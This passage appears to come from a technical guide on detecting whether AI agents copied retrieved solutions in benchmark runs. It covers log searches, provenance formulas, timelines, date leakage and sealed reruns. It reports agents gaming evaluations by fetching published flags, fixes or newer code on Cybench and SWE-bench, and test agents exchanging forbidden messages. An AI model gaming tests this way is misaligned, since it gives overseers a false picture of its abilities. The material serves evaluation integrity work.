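Once an investigator knows what text the model could read, they can check whether any of it ended up in the answer, mostly by searching the log for pieces of the answer. An investigator who compares the answer only with a page they already suspect will miss any other record that contains the same text.

### Searching the log

In the tabkit example, an agent fixed a bug in an invented spreadsheet library with 14 new lines, shortly after printing the published fix. The investigator first picks out the *distinctive elements* of those lines, details that two independent authors are unlikely to share, such as an odd constant, an unusual name or a mistake. They search for each element in every record from before the agent wrote it, including the sub-agent's records. They then set aside the elements that also appear in the task prompt, because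 the agent could have got those from the user, and list every record that contains any of the rest.

Suppose the search turns up the following:

| Element in the agent's lines | In the prompt? | Earlier records that contain it | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `last_column` | Yes | The printed fix | None |
| `for cell in row` | No | Nine records | Almost none, because the phrase is so common |
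| `strip_nulls` | No | `parser.py`, which the agent opened at step 2; the printed fix | Little, because the library already used this name |
| `_keep_tail` | No | The sub-agent's fetch; the printed fix | Good |
| `16381` | No | The sub-agent's fetch; the printed fix | Very good |
| `pad_count` | No | None | None |

The published fix stops reading a row after 16,381 columns. Excel's limit is 16,384, so 16,381 is probably a typo, and somebody working independently would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. The sub-agent's one-sentence report contained neither the number nor `_keep_tail`, so the printed fix is the only source in the log from which the main agent's model could have taken either one.

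The search should stop where the agent first wrote the element, because otherwise a later command that prints the agent's own file would count as a source. The files the agent started with should be treated like the prompt, which is why `strip_nulls` is such weak evidence.

An investigator needs a rule for choosing which elements of a long answer to trace. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe one for matching a language model's answers with its training data. They score each matching passage by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keep the passages with the lowest scores. If each token in a four-token passage makes up one in 1,000 tokens of the data, the passage scores one in a trillion. A six-token passage whose tokens each make up one in 50 scores about 64 in a trillion, so the shorter passage counts as more distinctive. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping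 the longest passages, but these led to less relevant documents. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses a similar tool, which keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer to drop common phrases that match by chance.

These scores measure how rare a passage is in general, but an investigator needs to know how rare it is among solutions to the same task. The `\Z` in the Django fix is rare in ordinary text, yet anyone who had read the bug report might write it. If other people or agents wrote fixes without seeing the published one, the best check is to look for the passage in those fixes.

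Researchers who trace agents' runs automatically have different rules for elements that appear in several earlier records. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier output to a later tool call only when they share an identifier, such as a URL or file name, that matches uniquely. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, links a step that opens a file or web page to the most recent earlier step that opened the same one. In one set of database tasks, however, Zhao links each important change to every earlier read, because the log doesn't show which read the agent used. This last rule is the safest for investigating copying, because dropping ambiguous matches can lose the true source and choosing the most recent match is a guess.

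### The search as a formula

Yun and colleagues give a formal version of this search. Let *s* be the string under investigation and *a* the action in which the agent used it. *E* is the set of external records, such as tool results, that were available before *a*, and ℓ(*e*) is the address of record *e* in the saved run. Then:

H(*s*, *a*) = { ℓ(*e*) : *e* ∈ *E* and *s* occurs in *e* }

H is the list of addresses of all earlier external records that contain the string. The match must be exact, including capital letters.

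In their example, an agent has to pay a bill. Its first action opens the bill, and the result contains the account number UK12345678901234567890. This result has the address `act-01.result`. The agent's second action sends money to that account. H therefore contains one address, `act-01.result`. The bank's confirmation repeats the account number, but it can't be a source for the transfer because the transfer produced it.

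The agents in this study also had to list the inputs behind each action, using short labels. For the transfer, the agent cited `in-3`. To find out what that means, we need a table that links each label to a record. If *B* is the set of labels the agent cited and *m*(*b*) is the address that the table gives for label *b*, then:

J(*s*, *a*) = H(*s*, *a*) ∩ { *m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B* }

The symbol ∩ means the items that are in both sets, so J contains the records that hold the string and that the agent cited. Here the table links `in-3` to `act-01.result`, and J contains only that address. If an old bank statement had contained the same account number, H would have had two addresses, but J would still have contained only the bill's.

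H is a much better guide than J to where the text could have come from, because J omits any page that the agent copied from but didn't cite. Neither set shows that the record influenced the agent.

### A correct guess is not a finding

Yun and colleagues tested whether language models can reliably do this kind of tracing. They used saved runs from the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing whether instructions planted in documents can hijack an agent. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 96 runs, 64 included an action suitable for the test. These 64 runs covered 13 tasks.

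Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. For each case, they received a packet of evidence and answered three questions: whether the string was in the user's request, which earlier records contained it (H), and which of those records the agent had cited (J). They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers worked out the correct answers mechanically from the complete records.

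In the first experiment, two models tried to find H. With the tool log alone, Luna succeeded in 60 of the 64 cases and Sonnet in all 64. When the packet also included the agent's explanation and citations, Luna succeeded in 55 and Sonnet in 63. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the agent's account helped them find the text.

The second experiment tested what happens without the table that links labels to records. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could work out J without it, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. The results for those 28 cases were:

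| Model | Had the table? | Rightly declined to answer | Gave a supported answer | Made an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet named a source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers happened to be right, including the one for the bank transfer. Sonnet gave the same answer for the transfer with the table, but people could check that answer only when the table was available.

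A method that is right 22 times out of 26 is good enough for deciding where to look next, but an investigator who has only the model's answer can't tell whether it is one of the 22 or one of the other four. Luna was right only 12 times out of 21, and guessing would probably be harder in a longer run with more records to choose from. A report should present a guess like this as a lead, together with the record that would confirm it.

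Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem. Without the table, Luna and Sonnet agreed on the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with meaningless codes didn't reliably help. Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26. A simple program that matched strings and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table, while both models gave between 12 and 16 wrong answers out of 64 even with the table. The program is therefore the better choice for exact strings and labels.

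The study is small, and the researchers removed the table on purpose, so we can't use it to estimate how often real logs lack one. Its practical advice still applies to copied code. If an agent writes "adapted from source 4", the developer needs a saved record of which page was source 4 in that run.

### When the copied words have changed

Exact matching fails when the agent paraphrases or translates the text, renames the variables, or copies an idea without its words. In the Warm Spell example, the agent took a trick from a blog post and wrote its own program in another language, so H would be empty for every line of that program. An empty H means only that no earlier record contains that exact string.

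Renamed variables are the easiest of these changes to handle. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) names JPlag and MOSS as the most widely used tools for comparing programs. Both tools turn each program into a sequence of symbols that represents its structure, then look for matching stretches. `total = price * 2` and `x = y * 2` have the same structure, so they still match despite the different names. Restructured code is harder to match, and Niehues (2025), in *Same Same But Different*, says that existing tools can't withstand refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. Niehues's tool, Nocte, converts programs into code property graphs, which represent how the parts of a program relate to each other, before comparing them.

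Paraphrased text calls for a search by meaning. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models wrote 200 fake research articles, each by merging two to four real ones. Teams had to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The best team searched for each sentence separately, combining word overlap with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). On average, its top ten results included 85% of an article's sources. Another team, which searched paragraph by paragraph using only word overlap, averaged 63% on the same measure.

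Numbers are especially useful for tracing a paraphrase. Greiner-Petter and colleagues observe that language models rarely change them when rewording a text. The 16381 in the tabkit fix might well remain even if a rewrite changed every name around it.

An investigator has a much easier search than these teams, because a log might contain a few hundred records instead of 100,000 articles. But every fake article in the competition had real sources, and the organisers favoured articles that still contained traces of them. A search by meaning always ranks some record first, even if the agent copied nothing. The investigator could run the same search on answers from agents that had no access to the solution, to judge how strongly a high rank suggests copying.

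Copied ideas are the hardest to trace, and automatic tools often miss them. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that most or all of the method came from earlier work without credit, and the original authors confirmed it. The share was 36% when it included claims whose original authors could not be reached. The worst cases had all passed an automated plagiarism check that searched for similar papers and used a language model to compare them.

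The experts gave their highest score when each part of the method corresponded to a part of a method in one or two earlier papers. An investigator can similarly write down a solution's steps and compare them with the steps in each retrieved record. This is slower than searching for strings and depends more on judgment. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume plagiarism, which helps find cases but may also make ordinary similarities look suspicious. Confirmation by the earlier authors was one safeguard. With an agent's log, an investigator could also mix in solutions that the agent never retrieved, without telling the reviewer which ones they are.

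### Rebuilding the route with AgentTrails

A retrieved solution may pass through several files and commands before it reaches the answer. A log lists these steps in order of time, but neighbouring steps may be unrelated, and a late step may use a file from an early one. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns such a log into a dependency graph, a diagram that links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used.

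AgentTrails first looks for exact links. If one step produces a file and a later command names that file, it connects the two steps. It then looks for weaker signs, such as shared values or search terms, and stores these as candidate links. A language model can propose changes to the graph, but the system rejects any that point to nonexistent records or put a result before its cause. The graph keeps the three kinds of link separate, so an investigator can tell exact matches from candidates and model suggestions.

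In the tabkit log, the URL of the fix would link the search result to the `curl` command that downloaded it, and the file name `p.diff` would link the download to the command that printed it. The printed fix and the edit of `parser.py` have no file name or URL in common, so the link between them would depend on shared code such as `_keep_tail`, which AgentTrails would treat as a candidate. The graph is very good at showing how the fix reached the agent, but weaker at showing that the agent used it in the edit, which matters most for establishing copying.

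Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AgentTrails has had little testing. They have marked the correct links by hand in ten logs, 234 in all, and call the early results promising, but the full evaluation is still under way. The field has no standard set of logs with known dependencies to test against. The researchers also haven't assessed the system on very long logs or large collections, and they say that asking a language model to work out the links from a full log does not scale. The demonstrations involve a physics problem and an analysis of genetic data, so they don't show how well AgentTrails would trace a copied solution.

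A plausible graph can also be misleading. Zhao used dependency graphs to predict whether agents' runs would fail, then rewired them so that each step kept the same number of links but pointed to different earlier steps. In six collections of runs, the correct graphs did not predict failure measurably better than the rewired ones. The test covered only prediction from a few summary figures, some of which the rewiring couldn't change, but it is still a good reason to check the individual links before relying on the whole graph.

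### Three strengths of match in CAISI's transcripts

The transcripts from CAISI contain a strong match, a weaker one and a case with no match to the solution at all.

The strongest example is GPT-5's run on Cybench, in which it searched a downloaded write-up for the prefix "HTB" and found the flag. Here *s* is the flag, *a* is the submission, and H contains the output of that search. Only the part after the prefix counts as evidence, because the agent had typed the prefix itself. An investigator should still search the other records, because CAISI once found that agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file left within their reach, and a flag from such a file would look the same in the answer. CAISI ran the 40 Cybench tasks varying numbers of times and found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge and one in which o3 did.

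OpenAI's o3 also looked up newer code on SWE-bench Verified. In the published example, it said it would download a change from GitHub for "a lesson", then fetched the latest version of the function it had to fix. This is good evidence that the model read the corrected code. But most of a newer file is usually the same as the old one, which the agent already had, so an investigator tracing the answer to the download should search only for lines that appear only in the new version. Each model attempted 498 tasks once, and CAISI found two runs solved with newer code, both by o3.

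The later commits that CAISI found Claude Opus 4 viewing did not include the fix, so they add nothing to H for the lines of the fix. But one of them changed the tests for the bug, so an investigator could search the answer for values from those tests. A match would suggest that the agent used a hint, which is a weaker claim than that it copied the solution.

Hamin and Edelman estimate that agents used looked-up solutions or newer code to solve at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI looked for these cases by giving three reviewer models each transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each reviewer scored its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those with an average score of at least 5. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing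 evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers were much more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly in security contests, where organisers hide flags in many different ways.

People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. This removes false accusations but can't recover cases that the reviewer models missed, and CAISI warns that there may be some. It describes its figures as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. The figures also cover older models. Jain's team found far more retrieval by the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, so CAISI's low rates are a poor guide to how often an investigator should expect a match today.

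## Putting the retrieval and the answer in order

A retrieval can explain only what the agent wrote after it. If an agent wrote a constant at 10:00 and first received the published solution at 10:05, it got the constant from somewhere else. If the retrieval came first, the order still doesn't prove that the agent copied the constant, because it might have written the same one without the retrieval.

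Investigators should compare the time of the retrieval with the time the distinctive element first appears anywhere in the run. Using the submission time instead would make nearly every retrieval look like a possible source, because agents submit their answers at the end. The element may appear much earlier, in a search query, a note, visible reasoning or a discarded draft. The model may have had it even before that, because transcripts often leave out some of the model's reasoning.

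A retrieval can also affect which of its existing drafts an agent submits. Suppose the agent drafts three fixes, then opens the published fix and submits the draft that matches it. The published fix can't be the source of that draft, but it may well be why the agent chose that draft.

### Five times to establish

The timeline starts before the run, when somebody publishes the solution.

| Event | Where to find the time | How the time can mislead |
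|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the solution | The page's stated date, its edit history, or the date of a commit | The author may add the solution to an older page, and git lets people set a commit's date themselves |
| A search engine indexes it | The first logged search that returned the page gives the latest possible time | The page may have been in the index long before that search |
| The agent receives the text | The tool result in the transcript | The log may give the time of the request, or the time when the harness saved the entry |
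| The agent first writes the element | The transcript, including queries, notes and drafts | The transcript may lack hidden reasoning or messages from before a compaction |
| The agent submits its answer | The harness's log, or the system that receives the answer | The answer may have waited in a queue, or the two systems may use different time zones |

An archived copy of a page is good evidence that the text existed by the date of the copy, but it doesn't show when the text first appeared. The lack of an earlier copy proves little, because archives save most pages only occasionally.

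Time zones cause no trouble if the log states them. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents that uses timestamps such as `2026-04-08T08:51:02Z`, where the Z means Coordinated Universal Time. The format also records a tool call and its result as two events with a shared identifier, so an investigator can tell when the agent requested a page and when it received the reply. Batched logs are harder to interpret. Some logging programs hold entries in memory and save them together, and if they add the time only when saving, a fetch and an edit several minutes apart can appear simultaneous.

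Clocks on different computers also disagree, and a difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of two events. Suppose an agent's script downloads a published fix, and only the network proxy records the download, at 10:06:15. The harness records the agent writing the matching lines at 10:06:20, so the download seems to come first. But both logs also contain the same ordinary fetch, timestamped 10:02:40 in the harness log and 10:02:31 in the proxy log. The proxy's clock is about nine seconds behind, so by the harness's clock the download happened at about 10:06:24, after the agent wrote the lines.

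This correction works only if both entries describe the same fetch. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that records made outside the agent's own software usually contain less information about the agent, so matching them to its actions takes extra work.

If no shared event is available, the investigator can treat each time as a range. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), a paper about stock exchanges, points to TrueTime, Google's clock system, which represents time this way. Suppose one event has the logged time *t*₁, which could be wrong by up to *e*₁ seconds in either direction, and another has *t*₂, which could be wrong by up to *e*₂. The first event certainly came first only if:

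*t*₂ − *t*₁ > *e*₁ + *e*₂

If each clock could be wrong by three seconds, a gap of four seconds settles nothing, but a gap of 46 seconds is plenty.

### Step order and parallel agents

Within one agent's transcript, the order of steps is much stronger evidence than the timestamps. The model writes each step after reading the messages before it, so a fetched page can affect only the steps that follow its result, even if every timestamp in the log is wrong. When an agent makes several tool calls in one step, the model writes them all before it sees any of the results, so the results of a search can't have influenced an edit that the agent requested in the same step.

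Step numbers don't help with two agents working in parallel, because step 12 of one may come before or after step 9 of the other. Computer scientists have long had the same problem with networks of computers. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" that doesn't need clocks. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in these cases:

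1. Both events belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. He explains that *a* → *b* means *a* could have affected *b*. An investigator needs to know whether the retrieval could have affected the answer in this way.

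*The Computer System Trail* (2026) illustrates the relation with four events on two computers, and the same pattern can easily occur with two agents:

- *a*: the first agent asks the second to write a program.
- *b*: the first agent fetches the published solution.
- *c*: the second agent receives the request.
- *d*: the second agent writes the solution's key constant.

Here *a* → *b*, *a* → *c* and *c* → *d*, but no chain connects *b* and *d*. Even if accurate clocks showed that the fetch happened an hour before the second agent wrote the constant, that agent could not have learned about the fetch from any recorded message. If the first agent had sent another message after the fetch, and the second had received it before writing the constant, *b* → *d* would hold. The investigator would next check whether that message contained the constant.

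The method depends on a record of every channel between the agents, including shared folders and message boards. Kainan and Hershman cite a review of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 test agents exchanged messages that their evaluation did not allow. An investigator with only the permitted messages could have mistaken many connected events for concurrent ones.

Sometimes nobody can establish the order. For example, two agents might share a folder that keeps no record of who opened which file. The investigator then has only timestamps, and if the gap between the fetch and the appearance of the constant is smaller than the possible clock error, either could have come first. The fetched file may still be the source, but the timeline is not evidence that it was.

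A harness that puts every agent's entries into one numbered list can hide this uncertainty. Event 212 may be listed before event 213 only because its entry reached the log first. *Engineered Simultaneity* makes the same criticism of the system that combines prices from American stock exchanges, which orders quotes from distant exchanges by when they arrive at one place. Lamport also described a way to number events with counters, now called Lamport clocks. Each message carries its sender's current number, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) notes that these numbers put any two events in order but don't show whether the events were concurrent.

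### A constant written before the fetch

Suppose an agent has to solve an invented puzzle called Coat Check by writing a program that gives each of twelve names a separate slot in a table of sixteen. The program turns each name into a number, multiplies it by a constant, and uses part of the result to choose the slot. Thousands of constants below a million would work. A blog post gives a solution that uses 584203, and someone who tried constants at random would be very unlikely to settle on the same one.

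The agent submits a program with that constant. Its log contains these entries:

| Step | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14:02:10 | Open the task file | The twelve names |
| 9 | 14:06:31 | Search for "multiplier twelve names sixteen slots" | Five titles with short excerpts |
| 14 | 14:11:05 | Write `MULT = 584203` in `slots.py` | File saved |
| 15 | 14:11:20 | Run the tests | All passed |
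| 22 | 14:19:48 | Fetch the blog post | The published solution |
| 23 | 14:20:30 | Add a check for empty names | File saved |
| 25 | 14:21:02 | Submit the program | Accepted |

The agent wrote the constant at step 14 and didn't fetch the blog post until step 22, so this copy of the number can't have come from the post. An investigator who looked only at opened pages would probably clear the agent.

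A search of the whole transcript, however, finds `584203` in the results of step 9, where an excerpt from a forum thread reads "584203 works for all twelve". The agent never opened the thread, but the model received the number five steps before writing it. Between steps 9 and 14, the agent ran no program that could have found a constant. The excerpt is now the best explanation for the number, and the main alternative is that the model remembered it from training.

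The fetch at step 22 may still explain other parts of the answer. If the blog post also checks for empty names, it could be the source of the check the agent added at step 23. The constant and the check therefore need separate timelines.

The case would be weaker if the agent had run a program at step 12 that tested constants and printed 584203. The agent could then have found the number by calculation. The investigator should still check where the program started counting, because a start at 584200 would suggest that the agent already had the number from the excerpt.

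Now suppose the agent's query at step 9 was "584203 multiplier twelve names". The same excerpt comes back, but it can't be the source of the number, because the model wrote the number in its query before the search ran. An automatic check could easily miss this if it stored the query and the results together as step 9 and compared only the step numbers, 9 and 14.

The number now first appears in the query, so the investigator has to look for its source in the first eight steps, the prompt and any notes the agent started with. If a program at step 7 tested constants and printed the number, the agent probably worked it out. If nothing earlier contains it, the agent most likely remembered it from training or got it from a source missing from the log. The search itself isn't evidence of copying, since agents sometimes search to confirm what they already believe.

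### Old pages with new information

An investigator often needs to know whether a solution was public when the agent ran, and usually relies on the page's date or a date-restricted search. Researchers who test AI forecasting depend on the same kinds of evidence when they ask models about past events and try to limit the models' searches to pages from before the outcome was known.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well such limits work. For about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they used Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters to request only pages from before each question opened. They collected around 100 pages per question on Google and slightly fewer on DuckDuckGo, then had a language model check the pages for later information.

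| Finding | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The first row is the most useful for an investigator who has one page to check. A third of the pages that passed the filter contained something newer than the cutoff, though most of those did not reveal the answer. A follow-up experiment used 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer, and these questions averaged 2.6 such pages each. A page's date is therefore a reasonable first guess about when a solution on it became public, but it isn't enough to support an accusation by itself.

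The problem gets worse as pages age. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained information from after a 2021 cutoff, compared with 26.6% for a 2025 cutoff. These rates are approximate, because the model and human reviewers gave the same score to only 76.1% of the 134 pages they both judged.

El Lahib and colleagues also traced how the later information got in. The owners of one page, a database of missile launches first published in 2017, had kept adding launches through 2023. Another page held a 2016 article with no later information in its own text, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as its last update, yet its text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so an investigator who relied on the "last updated" line would also have misdated its contents.

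A date-restricted search can mislead even if every page it returns is unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan", limited to articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic, that returned prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only later. So the results of repeating an agent's search today with a date limit are poor evidence of what the agent would have found at the time.

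Forecasting researchers now add further checks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter with a language model that looks for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a date filter and a similar detector, and still found later information in 1.37% of the search results that got through. Their agents could make four searches, each returning five results. If leaks were independent, an agent that received all 20 results would have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak.

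That is a big improvement on a date filter alone, though the two studies used different search tools and Ma's team gave its agents excerpts instead of whole pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching frozen copies of the web with known dates. For a run that has already finished, the closest substitute is an archived copy of the page or its edit history.

### Fixing a date in advance

An author who expects a dispute can use a hash to prove that a solution existed by a certain date. The author publishes the hash, which is called a commitment, and keeps the solution private. When the author later releases the solution, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches. Nobody has found two texts with the same hash under a standard hash function such as SHA-256, so the author can't substitute a different solution.

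A short answer needs extra protection. If someone published the hash of `584203`, a computer could quickly try every six-digit number and find the match. The author should therefore join a long random string *r* to the solution *s* before calculating the commitment *c*:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *s*)

The symbol ‖ means that one text follows the other. The author keeps *r* secret until releasing the solution.

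A commitment needs a reliable date. The author can get one from a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time and doesn't need to see the solution. Developers can protect an agent's log in the same way, but Kainan and Hershman warn that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete. A developer could delete a fetch from the log and then have the shortened version signed. Committing to each entry during the run leaves much less opportunity to delete one.

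The date an answer was released can help show whether an agent could have retrieved it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten mathematics research questions and posted the answers in encrypted form. They released the answers eight days later, at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on February 13, 2026. It was already February 14 in New York, so two accurate accounts could give different dates.

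A team at Google DeepMind had run its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the questions but could not get permission to publish the results before the deadline. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they emailed their solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m., 52 minutes before the release. Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that the solutions had existed before the deadline. This is strong evidence that the official answers were not the source, because the organisers held the dated copies. However, the team had mislabelled one file and left out one version's solution to problem 10, so the email can't date that solution.

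According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company shared its attempts at midnight, one minute after the official release time. That timing alone can't rule out that it copied the official answers, although a minute is hardly long enough to do so. Drafts dated earlier that week would be much better evidence of independent work.

Being first does not prove that a solution is independent, because there may be an even earlier source. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. All four experts who reviewed Aletheia's preferred solution to that problem judged it correct, and the email shows that the solution predates the official release. But the challenge allowed internet searches, and the email can't show whether the agent had found the older proof.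 To find out, an investigator would need the agent's search records and a comparison of the two proofs.

An older source doesn't prove copying either. Scientific American also reports that an archive held a sketch of a proof for problem 1 from one organiser's website. The models that the organisers tested still failed to fill in the gaps, and Aletheia returned no solution to that problem.

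## Testing whether the retrieved solution was used

An agent that reads a published solution and then writes a matching answer has usually copied it. But it might have written the same answer anyway, so an investigator has to find out what the agent writes without access to the solution.

The table lists four tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | What the investigator does | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
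|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Compares the answer with the source | The answer is closer to the source than independent answers are | It needs independent answers for comparison |
| Shared errors | Looks for the source's mistakes in the answer | The text probably came from this source or a copy of it | Many sources have no unusual mistakes |
| Regeneration | Deletes the source from the saved context and has the model write the passage again | The passage depended on the source at that step | Traces of the source may remain in the context |
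| Sealed rerun | Repeats the whole task without the source | The agent does worse, or writes something different, without the source | Removing the source may change other things too |

### Overlap and shared mistakes

Near-verbatim overlap is good evidence of copying when the passage is long and independent authors would write it differently. The best way to measure that variation is to collect answers from agents that never saw the source. Suppose ten such agents fix the bug in tabkit, the invented spreadsheet library, and each of their patches shares between two and five lines with the published fix. If the suspected patch shares 13 of its 14 lines, the task alone is unlikely to explain the overlap.

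A shared mistake, such as the 16,381 in the tabkit fix, can be convincing evidence of copying even when it is very short. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with multiple-choice medical questions. Some websites list the options in a different order from the test, which could at first mislead an agent that had found a leaked answer. If the agent wrongly picks option C because C was correct on the website, it has used the website, but a correct choice could have come from ordinary medical knowledge.

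### The removal effect

To measure how much the source helps, an investigator can run the task many times with the source and many times without it. The removal effect is the difference between the two success rates:

Δ = *p*(with) − *p*(without)

If the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs with the source and 10 of 20 without it, Δ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

One run of each kind isn't enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may solve a task once and fail it the next time. With *n* runs in each condition, the standard error of the effect is:

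SE = √( [*p*(with)(1 − *p*(with)) + *p*(without)(1 − *p*(without))] / *n* )

In the example, this is 0.13. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true effect could be from about 14 to 66 points. The next table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success with the source | Success without it | Removal effect | Runs in each condition |
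|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40 points | About 20 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 points | About 60 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | About 200 |

Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. *TRACER* (2026), a paper about which tool results an agent should keep in its context, restarts an agent twice from the same saved point, once with a change and once without. Both runs in a pair use the same random seed, and the paper repeats the pair with three seeds. Three pairs may be enough for an average over many cases, but they are too few to support an accusation in a single case.

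If the agent solves the task in even one sealed run, and the seal kept the source out, it didn't need the source. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it did, since an agent that can solve the task half the time without the source could easily fail once. Even after 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

The investigator should exclude the suspicious run when estimating the success rate with the source. That run attracted attention partly because it succeeded, so including it would make the source's effect look larger than it is.

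### Needing a solution and copying it

A removal effect on success shows whether the agent needed the solution. To test whether it copied, the investigator should also count how often the source's distinctive elements appear. For tabkit, the results might be:

| Outcome | With the fix in context | Without it | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch fixes the bug | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 points |
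| The patch contains `16381` | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 70 points |

These results would be strong evidence that the agent copies from the fix when the fix is available, even though the agent hardly needs it. An investigator who measured only the success rate would probably miss the copying.

The reruns show what the agent tends to do, but the investigator still has to connect that to the original run. Here the connection is easy because the original patch also contains `16381`. It gets harder if the provider has since updated the model or the web pages have changed.

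### Choosing where to restart

Regenerating one passage takes less compute than repeating a whole task. In the tabkit run, the agent printed the fix at step 10 and edited `parser.py` at step 11. The investigator can restore the conversation to just before the edit, replace the printed fix with an unrelated file of the same length, and have the model write the edit again.

This works only if nothing else in the context reveals the fix. If the model had already written "the limit is 16381" in its reasoning, deleting the printed file would leave the number in place, and the model would probably write it again. The sub-agent's report about the fix would also remain. The investigator should restart from before the model first saw the source, or delete every message that contains anything from it.

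*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains how easy it is to blame the wrong step for an agent's failure. In its example, a malicious message persuades a customer-support agent to issue a refund. Blaming the step that issues the refund would be a mistake, because it only carries out a decision made in the step before. The paper recommends changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes, since models that only read the transcript are poor at identifying the step that caused a failure. The best accuracy on one benchmark was about 14%. Finding a retrieved solution in a transcript is easier than identifying the cause of a failure, but deciding whether the solution affected the outcome is closer to that harder task.

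### Cursor's sealed rerun

The audit Jain describes combines reading transcripts with a sealed rerun. The 731 runs came from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditing model was given each task and the full transcript, but was not told whether the run had passed.

Jain's team then repeated the benchmark in the stricter harness, which restored each repository's original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except through a proxy that let the agent download software packages from approved registries.

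The auditor found a retrieved fix in 63% of the successes, or 54.9 points of the 87.1% score. The score fell by 14.1 points in the sealed setting. If nothing else changed, the agent solved about three-quarters of the tasks with retrieved fixes (40.8 of the 54.9 points) again without retrieval.

We can also set a minimum without assuming that the other tasks came out the same way, provided both runs used the same tasks. The agent failed 27.0% of tasks in the sealed setting. Even if all of those failures were on tasks it had earlier solved with a retrieved fix, it must still have solved just over half of the tasks it had earlier solved that way, or 27.9% of all tasks.

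Chance is a poor explanation for the fall. With one attempt at each of 731 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about four points. The harness's effect on other models is also informative:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
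| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

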